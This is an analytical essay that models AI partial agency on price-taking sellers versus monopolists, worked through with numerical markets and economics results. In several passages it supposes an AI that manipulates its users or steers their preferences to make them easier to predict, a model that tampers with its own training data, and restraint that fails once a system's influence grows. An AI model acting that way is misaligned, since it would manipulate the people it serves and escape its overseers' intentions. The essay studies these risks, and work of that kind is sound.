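# Price takers and price setters as a model of partial agency in AI systems

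## What price takers and monopolists hold fixed

In economics, a price taker is a buyer or seller that decides how much to trade while treating the market price as fixed. A wheat farmer is the usual example. A monopolist, the only seller of some good, also decides how much to sell, but accounts for how its sales affect the price. This difference gives a simple model of why an AI system might optimise some of the things it can influence and leave others alone. For example, a recommender system can become more accurate by learning what its users like or by changing them until they are easier to predict. It resembles the price taker if it only learns what they like.

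### Demand, cost and the equilibrium price

Demand is the relation between the price of a good and the amount that buyers will purchase. It nearly always slopes down, meaning that people buy more at a lower price. Sellers' decisions depend on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which tends to rise with output. For example, a farmer who wants another tonne of wheat has to plough worse land or pay for overtime. The equilibrium price is the one at which sellers want to sell exactly as much as buyers want to buy. At a higher price, unsold stock piles up and sellers cut their prices, while at a lower price, buyers go short and bid the price up.

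Suppose the price of wheat is $10 a unit. A price-taking farmer keeps producing until the marginal cost reaches $10. The farmer doesn't consider demand, because he expects to sell any amount at that price. This expectation is not strictly true, since growing more wheat does lower the price, but one farm lowers it so little that a farmer who accounted for the effect would still produce the same amount. The own-price effect is the change in the market price caused by one agent's own quantity.

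Suppose a monopolist sells 100 units at $10 and must cut its price to $9.95 to sell a 101st. Every buyer pays the new price, so revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,004.95. The extra unit adds only $4.95 because the monopolist loses five cents on each of the other 100. If the 101st unit costs $6 to make, a price taker would make it at a price of $9.95, but the monopolist would not. This is why a monopoly sells less and charges more than many small firms with the same costs would.

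The monopolist can move the price along the demand curve, but it also takes something as fixed, namely the curve itself and the tastes, incomes and alternatives that shape it. A firm that advertises, or lobbies to keep substitutes off the market, no longer takes all of these as given. The textbook monopolist can be said to use all of its influence only because its influence in the model is limited to one price.

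### Announcing a price and having power over it

In *I don't care who sets the price* (2025), an article for the newsletter Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that who announces a price doesn't determine whether a seller, such as a farmer or a shop, has power over it. A firm can post a price while having almost no discretion over what that price can be. For the comparison with AI, a useful definition of a price setter is an agent that counts its own effect on the price when it chooses, whoever announces the price.

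The standard demonstration is Bertrand competition, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who proposed it in 1883. Two firms sell identical goods, and each can make any amount at $6 a unit. Both post a price, and buyers go to whichever is cheaper. If both post $10, they split the customers, but either firm could win all of them by charging $9.99. The rival's best reply is then $9.98, and the undercutting continues until both charge $6. At that point a firm would sell at a loss if it cut its price further and sell nothing if it raised it. The two firms set their own prices but end up charging what many price takers would have charged.

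Albrecht explains the result through the demand each firm faces. While the rival charges $10, a firm has no customers at $10.01 and every customer at $9.99, so its own demand curve is flat. A monopolist whose customers will all pay up to $10 but no more is in the same position, because it can set a price of $15 but would sell nothing.

Each Bertrand firm works out the effects of its own price, holding only the rival's price fixed, and finds that it cannot profit from charging more than cost. So a competitive price is weak evidence that the sellers are disposed to act as price takers, because they may consider their influence and have nothing to gain from using it.

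The result also depends on strong assumptions. Limits on how much each firm can supply are enough to make it fail, and it may also fail when the same firms compete repeatedly. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which pricing algorithms learned higher prices when they kept meeting the same rival.

In experiments with human traders, Albrecht reports, prices set by sellers have ended up both below and above the competitive level. In 1964 the economist Vernon Smith compared markets in which only sellers could make offers with markets in which both sides could. Prices settled about 5% below the competitive level of $2.10 when only sellers made offers, and almost exactly at that level when both sides did. Smith's explanation was that whoever has to name a price first reveals information, and the other side can wait for something better.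 But in 1984 Smith, Jon Ketcham and Arlington Williams ran markets in which sellers posted prices that they could not revise during a period, which is closer to how shops work. In some of those designs prices stayed above the competitive level, and they were furthest above it when there were only three sellers, with different costs.

A case from railway history shows more clearly that posting a price is different from having market power. Until 1905 the Great Northern Railway had a near-monopoly over the wheat country of northern North Dakota, and it turned down every petition for new lines. Then a competitor, the Soo Line, announced 306 miles of track through the middle of the territory, and Great Northern hurried to add 250 miles of its own. Both companies posted their own tariffs throughout, but competition changed how much a high tariff would cost the company that posted it.

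### Partial and full agency

In September 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend), published the essay *Partial Agency*. Demski presents it as rough intuitions and works mainly from examples. In the essay, a partial agent optimises through some channels of influence while treating what flows through the others as fixed, whereas a full agent optimises through every channel it has.

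The central example is a formula from game theory:

a* = argmax f(a, a*), where the maximisation runs over a.

Here f is the agent's payoff, a is any strategy it might consider, a* is the strategy it settles on, and "argmax" means the a that makes f largest. The first argument of f, a, represents the direct effects of acting, and the second, a*, represents how the other players adjust because they know the agent's strategy. The agent varies the first argument while holding the second fixed. The strategy it chooses must equal the a* it held fixed, so finding a* means solving for a fixed point. When every player satisfies such an equation, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

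Ignoring the second argument can make an agent do worse. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver with a reputation for going straight wins more often, but an agent that holds the other driver's behaviour fixed misses that gain. Programmers can produce the same effect in a neural network with a stop-gradient, which makes the training procedure treat one path from the network's parameters to its score as a constant. Demski calls this "a kind of mathematically weird thing to do".

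The price fits into the ignored place. Let P(b) be the market price when a seller's output is b and everyone else's output is given, and let C(a) be the cost of producing a. Then write

f(a, b) = P(b) × a − C(a).

The price taker chooses the output a that maximises f(a, b), treating the price P(b) as fixed. In equilibrium, P(b) must be the price that the seller's own output helps to produce, so b equals a*, which gives Demski's equation. The monopolist has the same payoff function but maximises f(a, a), so both arguments change together.

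There is a wrinkle in the fit. In Demski's game-theory example the ignored channel runs through what other players know about the strategy, apart from anything the agent physically does, and he labels it "acausal" for that reason. The own-price effect is ordinary causation: the wheat arrives and the price falls. His example of supervised learning, in which a model learns from questions paired with correct answers, is closer. The model's parameters affect its total error through the quality of each answer, and they could also affect it by tampering with later questions. A slightly worse answer now might make many later questions easy. Ordinary training gives the tampering no particular credit for the later gain, so the model is optimised through one channel and not the other. (Demski goes on to claim that selection processes tend to reward partial agency by default, which is a much larger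 and more contested proposition.)

His examples also include an AI that respects its off switch and one that refrains from manipulating people. He writes that the concept is "probably confused", that the division into partial and full is crude, and that full agency may be an ideal that does not hold up under close inspection. The market model helps a little with that last worry, because it contains a short list of channels and "every channel" has a definite meaning. For an AI system in the world the list is open-ended, so calling the system a full agent is a claim about some particular list of channels.

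### Where the analogy comes from

Demski's essay does not use the price taker as an example, but John Wentworth's *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, which also circulated among alignment researchers, had connected price taking with gradients a year earlier, in 2018. It follows a supply chain from natural gas to ethylene to plastic to food containers. No company in the chain is big enough to move prices much, so each takes them as fixed when it maximises profit. Wentworth shows that the equilibrium prices of the intermediate goods then match the derivatives that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, would compute for the same chain. His subject is how markets compute, and he does not ask what it means for an agent to leave some of its influence unused.

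Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) make the comparison with AI systems explicit in *Performative Power*, a paper about competition between digital platforms. A platform that trains a model to predict its users can fit the model to data it has already observed, which they call ex-ante optimisation. Or it can take into account that deploying the model will change what users do, and choose the model that performs best after the change. They liken the ex-ante approach to the conduct of a price taker under perfect competition, and show that a firm with little power to change its users can do little better than to optimise ex ante. One of their models also gives a result like Bertrand's, in which two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to drive each firm's power to zero. Their interest is in antitrust and they do not use Demski's terms in the comparison, but reading the price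 taker as a case of partial agency connects their work to his.

The translation runs as follows.

| In the market | In an AI system | For a video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The system's output | The videos it shows |
| Price | Whatever the output shifts, such as user preferences, future data or an overseer's judgement | What viewers come to like |
| Market share | The system's share of influence over that thing | How much of people's viewing passes through it |
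| Price taker | Fits its output to that thing as it stands | Learns current tastes |
| Monopolist | Also counts how its output will change that thing | Steers tastes towards what is easy to predict |

The market-share row is the loosest comparison, because nobody has a way to divide influence over human taste into shares that add up to 100%. Still, *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it talks only to its own developers or to millions of people. The price row needs care too. A price is a single number that falls as the seller produces more, whereas preferences are many things at once and may well move in the system's favour. A monopolist that takes its influence on price into account therefore sells less, while a recommender that takes its influence on preferences into account may try harder to change them.

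### Small, or built that way

The farmer takes prices as fixed because the farm is too small to affect them. If one farmer bought all the wheat land in the country and kept planting as though the price were fixed, we would find it odd. The worry about AI is that its restraint might likewise last only while the system has too little influence to be worth using.

There is some reason to expect this influence to grow as systems become more capable. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that mainstream AI development treats the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, for example by training on static text and scoring on benchmarks that never respond to the system. They suggest that this error may be tolerable for a weak system, because people and institutions adapt to it only slightly, but that a more capable system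 gives everyone around it stronger reasons to adapt. This is a position paper, and it argues for the claim about capability without measuring it. The claim also concerns the size of the influence and leaves open whether the system takes it into account, which a model that learned to treat the world as fixed does not start doing just because its influence is large.

An agent might behave like a price taker for two reasons. Price taking by size means that the agent's effect on the price is too small to be worth counting. Price taking by design means that somebody built, trained, selected or instructed the agent to ignore that effect, however large. A state-owned power company under orders to expand until marginal cost equals the current price is a price taker by design, even if it supplies the whole country.

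*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI of this second sort, a predictor trained to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training objective depends only on a fixed dataset and a set of prior assumptions, so the consequences of releasing a prediction never feed back into training as a reward. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, which correspond to the own-price effect, but it would have no incentive to bring them about. So far the proposal consists of a specification and a proof under stated assumptions. The proof covers only the predictor, which somebody could still build into a system that pursues goals.

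The two sorts of price taker can behave identically while the agent is small, but their behavior differs as it grows. Restraint by size should weaken as the agent's market share increases, at a rate that one can in principle calculate from that share. Restraint by design has no such calculable decline, and it fails only if training never instilled it or something later weakened it.

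## The two optimisation problems worked through in one market

A market with simple numbers makes it possible to calculate how fast restraint by size weakens as a seller grows. Suppose that buyers will take a total of Q units when the price in dollars is

P = 120 − Q.

Each extra unit on the market lowers the price by a dollar. Each of the n identical sellers pays n × q²/2 to make q units, so its marginal cost is n × q.

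The n in the cost formula keeps the comparison between few and many sellers fair. If one large farm is split into ten equal plots, each farmer runs into the bad soil ten times as soon as a single owner would, so marginal cost climbs ten times as fast. When the sellers together produce Q = n × q, each one's marginal cost is Q and their total cost is Q²/2. Changing n therefore changes how many sellers share the industry's influence over the price, but not the cost of producing any given total.

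### The order of the steps

The price taker treats P as a fixed number. Its profit is P × q − n × q²/2, which is highest when marginal cost equals the price, so n × q = P. The seller doesn't use the demand curve in this calculation. Adding up the sellers' output gives a total supply of Q = P. Buyers must also want that total at the market price, which happens at Q = 60 and P = 60. Together, the sellers take in $3,600, spend $1,800 and make a profit of $1,800.

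The monopolist, for whom n = 1, puts the demand curve into its profit before maximising:

(120 − Q) × Q − Q²/2 = 120Q − 1.5Q².

This is highest where 120 − 3Q = 0. The monopolist sells 40 units at $80, takes in $3,200, spends $800 and keeps $2,400.

In the notation of the previous section, the price taker maximises f(a, b) and then sets b equal to a, while the monopolist sets b equal to a before maximising.

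Macroeconomists call the price taker's order of steps "big K, little k", where K is the capital of the whole economy and k is that of one firm. Their models often use a single "representative" firm to stand for thousands of real ones, and treating it as a monopolist because it is the only firm in the model would be a mistake. QuantEcon's *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, a free online lecture, explains this method using output instead of capital. The modeller treats total output Y as beyond the firm's control while solving for the firm's own output y, and only then imposes Y = n × y. The lecture's first example has a straight-line demand curve and quadratic costs, like the market here.

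If each seller replaced Q with n × q before maximising, it would choose the q that makes n × q equal to 40, whatever n is. A hundred small farms would then together produce as much as a monopolist, because each would calculate as though the other ninety-nine would copy it. Perfect collusion has the same result. The sellers in this model are therefore price takers only because the modeller substitutes after maximising.

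QuantEcon also works through a version that runs over time, in which firms pay to change their output from one period to the next. With the lecture's numbers, output eventually settles at about 2,000 units when the firms take prices as given and about 1,000 when a monopolist faces the same demand. Because production itself costs nothing in this example, the price takers keep expanding until the price reaches zero, while the monopolist stops at a price of $50.

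### What the price taker gets wrong

A price taker can forecast the price perfectly. QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior*, a chapter on how economists model beliefs, splits "rational expectations" into two requirements: people do the best they can given the constraints they perceive, and those perceptions are consistent with one another. The ordinary competitive market meets both. In our example, every seller expects $60 and the price is $60.

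A single seller that takes the price as fixed wrongly believes it would still get $60 a unit if it made only 40 units, when it would get $80. In equilibrium it never discovers this mistake, because it never varies its output and so never sees the price respond. Similarly, an AI system could predict its surroundings very accurately and still fail to account for its influence over them when it chooses what to do.

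The equilibrium conditions also don't show how sellers arrive at $60. Suppose they all expect a total output of 40, and hence a price of $80. They make 80 units, and the price drops to $40. If they expect $40 next time, they make 40 units, the price returns to $80, and the cycle repeats. *Expectations and Behavior* describes a remedy in which sellers move their expectations only part of the way towards the latest result. In this market, moving halfway reaches the equilibrium in one step, because 60 is halfway between the 40 units the sellers expected and the 80 they made, but other markets need other step sizes.

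### Sellers that count some of their influence

Most real markets lie between a crowd of price takers and a monopolist. In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot set out a theory of these markets in *Researches into the mathematical principles*, using the example of two people who own identical springs and sell the water in one market. Economists now call this model Cournot competition. Each seller chooses a quantity, accounting for its effect on the price but treating the other sellers' quantities as fixed.

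A Cournot seller is a price setter in the sense used here, though it never announces a price. It is still a partial agent if the list of channels includes its rivals' reactions, because it ignores those reactions when choosing its output.

In our market, selling one more unit costs a Cournot seller a dollar on each of the q units it already sells. It therefore produces until P − q = n × q, where a price taker would go on until P = n × q. A seller might also count only part of the effect. Write λ for the fraction it counts, from 0 for a price taker to 1 for a Cournot seller. Its condition is then

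P − λ × q = n × q.

Economists who study industries usually write the condition for the market as a whole:

P + θ × Q × P′(Q) = marginal cost.

Here P′(Q) is the slope of the demand curve, which is −1 in our market, and θ is the conduct parameter. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, explain that θ is 0 under perfect competition and 1 when sellers maximise their joint profit. Cournot competition between n sellers corresponds to θ = 1/n, though they note that this is only sure to hold for certain cost functions, such as those with constant marginal cost or, as in our market, straight-line marginal cost. *Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) traces the use of one equation for all three cases to a 1982 paper by the economist Timothy Bresnahan. In our market the value of θ follows from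 the assumptions, whereas most work on θ tries to estimate it from market data.

Since each seller makes Q/n, the seller's condition turns into the market's if θ = λ/n. Solving for output gives

Q = 120/(2 + θ).

When every seller counts its whole effect (λ = 1), the results are as follows.

| Sellers (n) | θ | Total output | Price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | $80 | $2,400 |
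| 2 | 0.5 | 48 | $72 | $2,304 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 57.1 | $62.90 | $1,959 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 59.7 | $60.30 | $1,818 |

Price takers produce a total of 60 for any n. Ten sellers that fully account for their influence on the price produce within 5% of that, and a hundred produce within 0.5%.

Cournot described this limit in a chapter on "unlimited competition". He supposed that each seller's output is so small that removing it would not appreciably change the price. The term for the seller's own influence can then be dropped from the equation "without sensible error", leaving price equal to marginal cost. He thought that this described many products, including the most important ones. His sellers are price takers because they are small, and the price-taking rule approximates what they would do if they calculated exactly.

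In the limit, the outcome depends on each seller's size relative to the market. *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, a University of Toronto tutorial, makes this precise for a market that anyone can enter, where each firm has some output at which its average cost is lowest. In a Cournot equilibrium, total output falls short of the competitive level by at most that output of a single firm. If a firm's average cost is lowest at 1% of total demand, the firms together produce at least 99% of what price takers would supply. The result does not require a straight-line demand curve.

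### When size and inattention give the same result

Output depends on λ and n only through the ratio λ/n. A monopolist that counts a hundredth of its influence therefore sells 59.7 units at $60.30, as a hundred Cournot sellers do together. One that counts half of its influence sells 48 units, the same total as two Cournot sellers. Total profit also matches, because total cost doesn't depend on n. A large agent that ignores its influence and a tiny one that counts it can therefore leave the market in the same state, and someone who saw only the price and total output could not tell them apart.

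A hundred Cournot sellers and a hundred price takers produce almost the same output, but the results differ when each group merges into one firm. If the Cournot sellers merge and the new firm still counts its whole effect on the price, output falls from 59.7 to 40 and the price rises by almost $20. If the price takers merge and the new firm still ignores its effect on the price, output stays at 60.

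This makes it hard to judge an AI system while it is small. With a hundred sellers, whether all or none of them count their influence on the price makes a difference of 0.3 units out of 60, compared with 20 units when there is one seller. A test at the smaller scale would need to detect a difference of half a percent to predict a difference of a third, and nobody has an exact demand curve for an AI system to compare its behaviour with.

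### What it is worth to count one's influence

So far every seller has counted the same share of its effect on the price. To find one seller's incentive to start counting its effect, suppose that all sellers are at the price-taking outcome and one starts counting while the others keep their quantities fixed.

Ten sellers each make 6 units and sell them at $60, which equals their marginal cost. If one seller holds back a little output, it loses almost nothing on the unsold units, and the price of the rest rises by $1 per unit withheld. Its marginal gain therefore starts at $6 per unit held back, $1 for each of the 6 units it was selling. That gain falls by $12 for each further unit, because the seller forgoes a growing margin on what it withholds and has fewer units left to sell at the higher price. Its profit is highest when it holds back half a unit, selling 5.5 units at $60.50 and raising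 its profit from $180 to $181.50.

For n sellers, the gain starts at 60/n dollars per unit and shrinks by n + 2 for each unit withheld. The best cut is a fraction 1/(n + 2) of the seller's output, and the gain as a share of its profit is

1/(n × (n + 2)).

| Sellers (n) | Price change from a 1% change in own output | Best cut in own output | Gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 33% | 33% |
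| 2 | 0.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.98% | 0.01% |

Influence over the price falls as 1/n, but the reward for using it falls roughly as 1/n². The reward falls faster because a smaller seller gains less from each percent of output it holds back and also has reason to hold back a smaller percentage, and these two reductions multiply. The table shows that when a seller's market share grows from 1% to 10%, its influence rises tenfold and the relative reward for using that influence rises 85-fold. Restraint that depends on a seller being small can therefore look very secure and then weaken much faster than the seller's share grows.

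Assuming that the other sellers keep their quantities fixed may overstate the reward. If they are price takers, they produce more when the price rises, which offsets part of the rise and reduces the gain to 1/(4n² − 1). For ten sellers, that is 0.25% instead of 0.83%. The gain still falls with the square of n.

A similar pattern appears in a market that works differently. *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* (Rustichini, 1990) studies trade between m buyers and m sellers who each know privately what the good is worth to them. They report how much they want to trade, and the price balances the reports. Each trader has a reason to misreport a little to shift the price. In the symmetric equilibria the paper analyses, the misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and its influence at least as fast as 1/m². In our market, the cut in output corresponds to the misreport.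 The cut is about 1/n of the seller's output and raises the price by about 1/n².

The square arises because small departures from the best choice reduce the payoff very little, which is a general property of maximisation. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* describes how the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this property in 1985, and gives their definition of "near rational" behaviour, in which a person who doesn't fully adjust to a shock loses only in proportion to the square of the shock. Akerlof and Yellen showed that such behaviour by some firms could still affect the economy in proportion to the shock itself. Something similar happens with our ten sellers. Each would gain only 0.83% by being the first to count its influence, but if all ten count it, the price is nearly 5% higher than if none of them does.

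These figures all assume equal sellers, and having many participants is much less reassuring when one of them is big. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, analysed the same two optimisation problems for computer networks. Users choose how much data to send over a link, and the link charges them a price equal to its marginal cost, which rises with total traffic. Users who take the price as given share the link in the way that creates the most total value net of cost. Users who are "price anticipating", meaning they include the price formula in their own problem as a Cournot seller does, can waste up to a third of that value when marginal cost is a straight line.

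In the proof, the loss approaches the full third as the number of users goes to infinity. In the worst case, the user who values the link most holds back to keep its own price down, and many tiny users with less valuable traffic fill part of the space. In our market of equal sellers, the corresponding loss is 11% with a monopolist and 0.23% with ten Cournot sellers. So n is a good guide to restraint only when it reflects the size of the largest participant.

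### Ignoring a variable because its expected gradient is zero

Tetraspace, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, tried to formalise Demski's essay on partial agency, and the result fits this market closely. An agent has a reward R(x, y), where x is what it thinks about and y is what it doesn't. At each step, it changes x in whatever direction would raise R if y stayed fixed. But y depends on x, so it changes too, and the agent takes its next step from the new values.

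With x as output and y as the price, this is the price taker's procedure broken into small steps. The seller adjusts its output to suit the current price, the price responds, and the seller adjusts again. If the steps are small enough, output settles at the price-taking level instead of cycling endlessly between 40 and 80 units.

A single seller that follows this procedure can steadily reduce its own profit. If it starts at the monopoly output of 40, the price is $80 and marginal cost is $40, so producing more looks profitable and it expands until output reaches 60. Each step would raise its profit if the price stayed fixed, but the price falls as output grows, and profit drops from $2,400 to $1,800. Tetraspace found algebraically that the same can happen to an agent that collects rewards over a series of episodes and weights each episode by how much it cares about it. A step that increases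 the weighted sum can reduce the total. The weights play much the same role as λ does here.

Tetraspace also asked when an agent would have good reason to ignore y. The agent loses nothing by ignoring y, at least for small changes, if the expected gradient of its reward through y is zero. This means that the effect of a small change in x on y would not, on average, change the reward.

For our sellers this gradient is never exactly zero. At the price-taking outcome, one more unit of output lowers the price enough to cost a seller 60/n dollars, which is $60 for a single seller and 60 cents for one of a hundred. Sellers who are price takers because they are small therefore nearly satisfy the zero-gradient condition. A seller that is a price taker by design may ignore its effect on the price even when that effect costs it the full $60. A zero expected gradient can therefore explain why some agents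 are partial, but it isn't necessary for partial agency. Tetraspace made the same point about a closely related version of the condition.

The word "expected" allows for a case that the market example leaves out, in which an agent has a great deal of influence but doesn't know which way to use it. A large grain trader, for example, may be able to push the price of wheat up or down but not yet know whether it will be buying or selling next month. If the two are equally likely and the amounts are the same, a higher price is worth nothing to the trader on average, so it has no reason to push. Similarly, a recommender might have no idea whether steering viewers towards one kind of video would make them easier or harder to predict.

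As with price taking by size, the agent has nothing to gain from its influence. But this restraint depends on what the agent knows. Once the trader learns that it will be selling, the expected gradient is no longer zero, even though its share of the market hasn't changed.

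## When being small makes influence worthless, and when it does not

In the previous section's market, a seller's gain from taking its influence on the price into account fell roughly as 1/n². That market had equal sellers and a straight demand curve. Economists have spent decades working out how much of the result holds without these simplifications, and quite a lot of it does. But each theorem has conditions, and where they fail, a small agent can have a great deal of influence.

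### A market in which nobody has influence

Early writers on competitive equilibrium mostly assumed price taking without explaining it. The mathematician Abraham Wald admitted in 1936 that his analysis relied on each participant believing that "his own transactions do not influence the prevailing prices".

Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, built a model in which a price taker's belief that it cannot affect prices is exactly true. In a finite market every trader has some influence, however slight, so Aumann represented the traders as all the points on a line from 0 to 1. Total supply and demand are then integrals along the line. Changing a function at a single point leaves its integral unchanged, so one trader can double its purchases or leave the market without changing any total.

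He then compared two accounts of where trade might end up. In a competitive equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand, and each trader picks the best bundle of goods they can afford. The other account, the core, is defined without prices. An allocation of goods is in the core if no group of traders could make all its members better off by withdrawing and trading only among themselves. If one person has bread and another has wine, many bargains are in the core, including some in which the tougher negotiator takes nearly all the benefit. In Aumann's continuum, the core contains only the competitive allocations, which leaves no room for hard bargaining.

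The assumptions are weak. Every good must be present in the market, every trader must always want more of each good, and preferences must not flip when a bundle changes very slightly. A technical condition also rules out pathological sets of traders. Traders can differ in their tastes and in what they own, and they need not be able to rank every pair of bundles. Aumann didn't include production, and he left the proof that an equilibrium exists to a later paper.

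The result is false for any finite number of traders, as Aumann stressed, so it does not show how close a market of a thousand traders comes to the ideal. It also assumes from the start that no individual trader has influence. Aumann said the model is inappropriate where some participants are individually significant, and gave General Motors as his example.

A later result gives a condition under which such participants can be ignored. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) studied firms that invest and compete over many years. They defined an "oblivious" equilibrium, in which each firm considers its own position and the long-run average state of the industry but ignores what its competitors are currently doing. In large markets, this approximates the equilibrium among firms that track every competitor, provided that the distribution of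 firms has a "light tail", roughly meaning that very large firms are rare enough not to dominate.

### What a trader gains by misreporting

Economists studying finite markets usually ask how much a trader could gain by lying. Suppose an auctioneer collects everyone's demand and supply curves and announces the price at which total demand equals total supply. A trader who takes that price as given has no reason to lie, but one who accounts for its own influence on the price may understate its demand or overstate its costs to shift it.

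Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that this problem extends beyond one kind of auction. His result, described in Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, concerns economies with finitely many people who exchange goods they already own. In these economies, no rule can make honesty every trader's best policy, whatever the others do, while also always reaching an efficient allocation and never leaving anyone worse off than without trade. An allocation is efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

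In the market with P = 120 − Q, a seller profits from lying about its costs for the same reason it profits from holding back output. If one of two sellers overstates its marginal cost by a third while everyone else is honest, its profit rises from $900 to $960. With a hundred sellers, the most profitable lie is an overstatement of 0.5%, which raises profit by 0.0025%. The gain never reaches zero, which is consistent with Hurwicz's result, but a seller might reasonably ignore a gain this small.

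Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that this shrinkage is fairly general. As the number of consumers grows, the most that any one of them can gain by manipulating the price goes to zero if the economy grows by replication, so that a market twice as large contains two of every original participant. The same is true if the growing economies approach a limit at which the equilibrium price responds continuously to what people report. If the price can jump at that limit, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gain shrinks to zero, and the electricity market described below shows how much that can matter.

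Traders who gain little from lying also lose little by it, so they might all still lie, a little or a lot, if the others' lies make it worthwhile. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that when traders announce demand curves in a large economy, each usually gains little by lying, whatever the others do, yet the equilibrium among strategic traders can be far from the competitive outcome. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about one agent's motives than about the state of the whole market.

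Jackson and Barbera (1995) characterised all the rules that make honesty exactly optimal in exchange economies and found that people must trade in proportions fixed in advance, such as two loaves for a bottle of wine. Nobody can influence these proportions by what they report, but the proportions will rarely balance supply and demand. Larger economies can accommodate more of them, but the rules remain inefficient however large the economy grows. In a large ordinary market, honesty is only nearly optimal, but the outcome under honest reports is efficient.

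### Not knowing when one matters

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) develops a more practical standard. A rule is strategy-proof if honesty is a participant's best choice whatever the others report. It is strategy-proof *in the large* if, with enough participants, honesty is nearly best for someone who knows only how the others' reports are likely to be distributed. The others' reports must be independent draws from one distribution that gives every type of report some chance of occurring.

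The result depends on uncertainty about other bidders' demand. Suppose an auction sells two bonds per bidder at a single price, and you know that everyone else will bid for exactly two bonds at $100. If you ask for one bond instead of two, a bond goes unsold and the price falls from $100 to zero, even with a million bidders. This stops working if the others' demand is uncertain in the range that determines the price, because you no longer know that supply and demand are exactly equal.

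The chance that one particular coin toss decides whether heads come up at least half the time is about 8% with a hundred tosses and 0.8% with ten thousand. It falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. In a broad class of the rules that Azevedo and Budish consider, the gain from lying falls at least about that fast as the number of participants, n, grows. This upper bound on the gain falls much more slowly than 1/n², but it also covers rules under which one person's report can make the outcome jump.

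Their condition therefore depends partly on what bidders know, as did the grain trader's restraint in the previous section. A human or AI bidder that learned to predict everyone else's bids exactly could exploit the moments when its own bid is decisive, even if it were no larger than before.

Azevedo and Budish also distinguish lying to move the market price from lying to get a better deal at a given price. Most government bond auctions are either uniform-price, where every winner pays the same clearing price, or pay-as-bid, where each winner pays what it bid. Say a bidder values a bond at $100 and expects the auction to clear at $90. In the uniform-price auction it can bid $100 and pay $90. In the pay-as-bid auction it does better to bid $91, understating the bond's value to it, even if it is a price taker with no influence over the clearing price.

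The evidence they review fits this division. Studies of bond auctions found considerable understatement in pay-as-bid auctions and negligible understatement in uniform-price auctions, in one case with as few as 13 bidders. This suggests that the approximation can be good in markets much smaller than those for which the large-market theorem guarantees it.

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School adopted a course allocation system that meets the standard. Its training manual told students to take prices as given: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)". The reason given for acting as a price taker is that each student is a small part of the market. A student who could somehow bid on behalf of half the class would no longer have that reason to follow the instruction.

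### Prices that react sharply

Postlewaite and Roberts's condition about continuous prices can fail in a market of any size. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, gives an example, shown here with a million buyers and a million units for sale. All but one of the buyers want one unit each and will pay up to $1 for it. The last buyer's demand is more flexible, and at a price of $1 it also wants one unit. If everyone is honest, the price is $1. But the last buyer can claim that a unit is worth only one cent to it. The others still want only 999,999 units at any lower price, so the auctioneer has to lower the price to a cent to sell the millionth. The last buyer still gets its unit and saves 99 cents, as does every other buyer.

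This buyer has a millionth of the market but nearly complete control of the price, because the other buyers' demand does not respond to price in the relevant range. If the entire market is copied a hundred times, there are 100 flexible buyers. When one withdraws, the other 99 buy slightly more as the price falls, which limits the fall to about a cent. This is why the theorem holds when the market is replicated. Watt proves more generally that each buyer's influence falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of buyers, if every buyer's demand responds to price by at least some minimum amount.

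Electricity markets come close to the first version of the example. Many customers don't see the hourly price, and power is costly to store. Suppose customers need 100 units in some hour whatever the price, all the power stations together can supply 103, and one company owns 5 of those units, less than 5% of capacity. The other companies can supply only 98, so the last 2 units have to come from this company. Economists call such a supplier pivotal.

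The company does better to offer its electricity at a very high price and sell the 2 units that nobody else can supply than to withdraw everything, which would cause a shortage and earn it nothing. Suppose the price would otherwise be $50, the company's cost is $30 a unit, and regulators cap the price at $1,000. Selling 5 units at $50 earns a profit of $100, while selling 2 units at $1,000 earns $1,940. By comparison, one of twenty equal sellers in the market with P = 120 − Q also has about 5% of its market, but would gain about 0.2% by being the first to take into account its influence on the price.

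The company loses its power as soon as the other suppliers can meet all of the demand. If customers need only 95 units, the others can supply them all, and the company sells nothing if it asks for $1,000. A little flexibility among customers would have the same effect. If buyers of 2 units were willing to switch off whenever the price went above $80, the company could sell nothing above $80, and selling 2 units at $80 would earn it the same $100 as behaving competitively.

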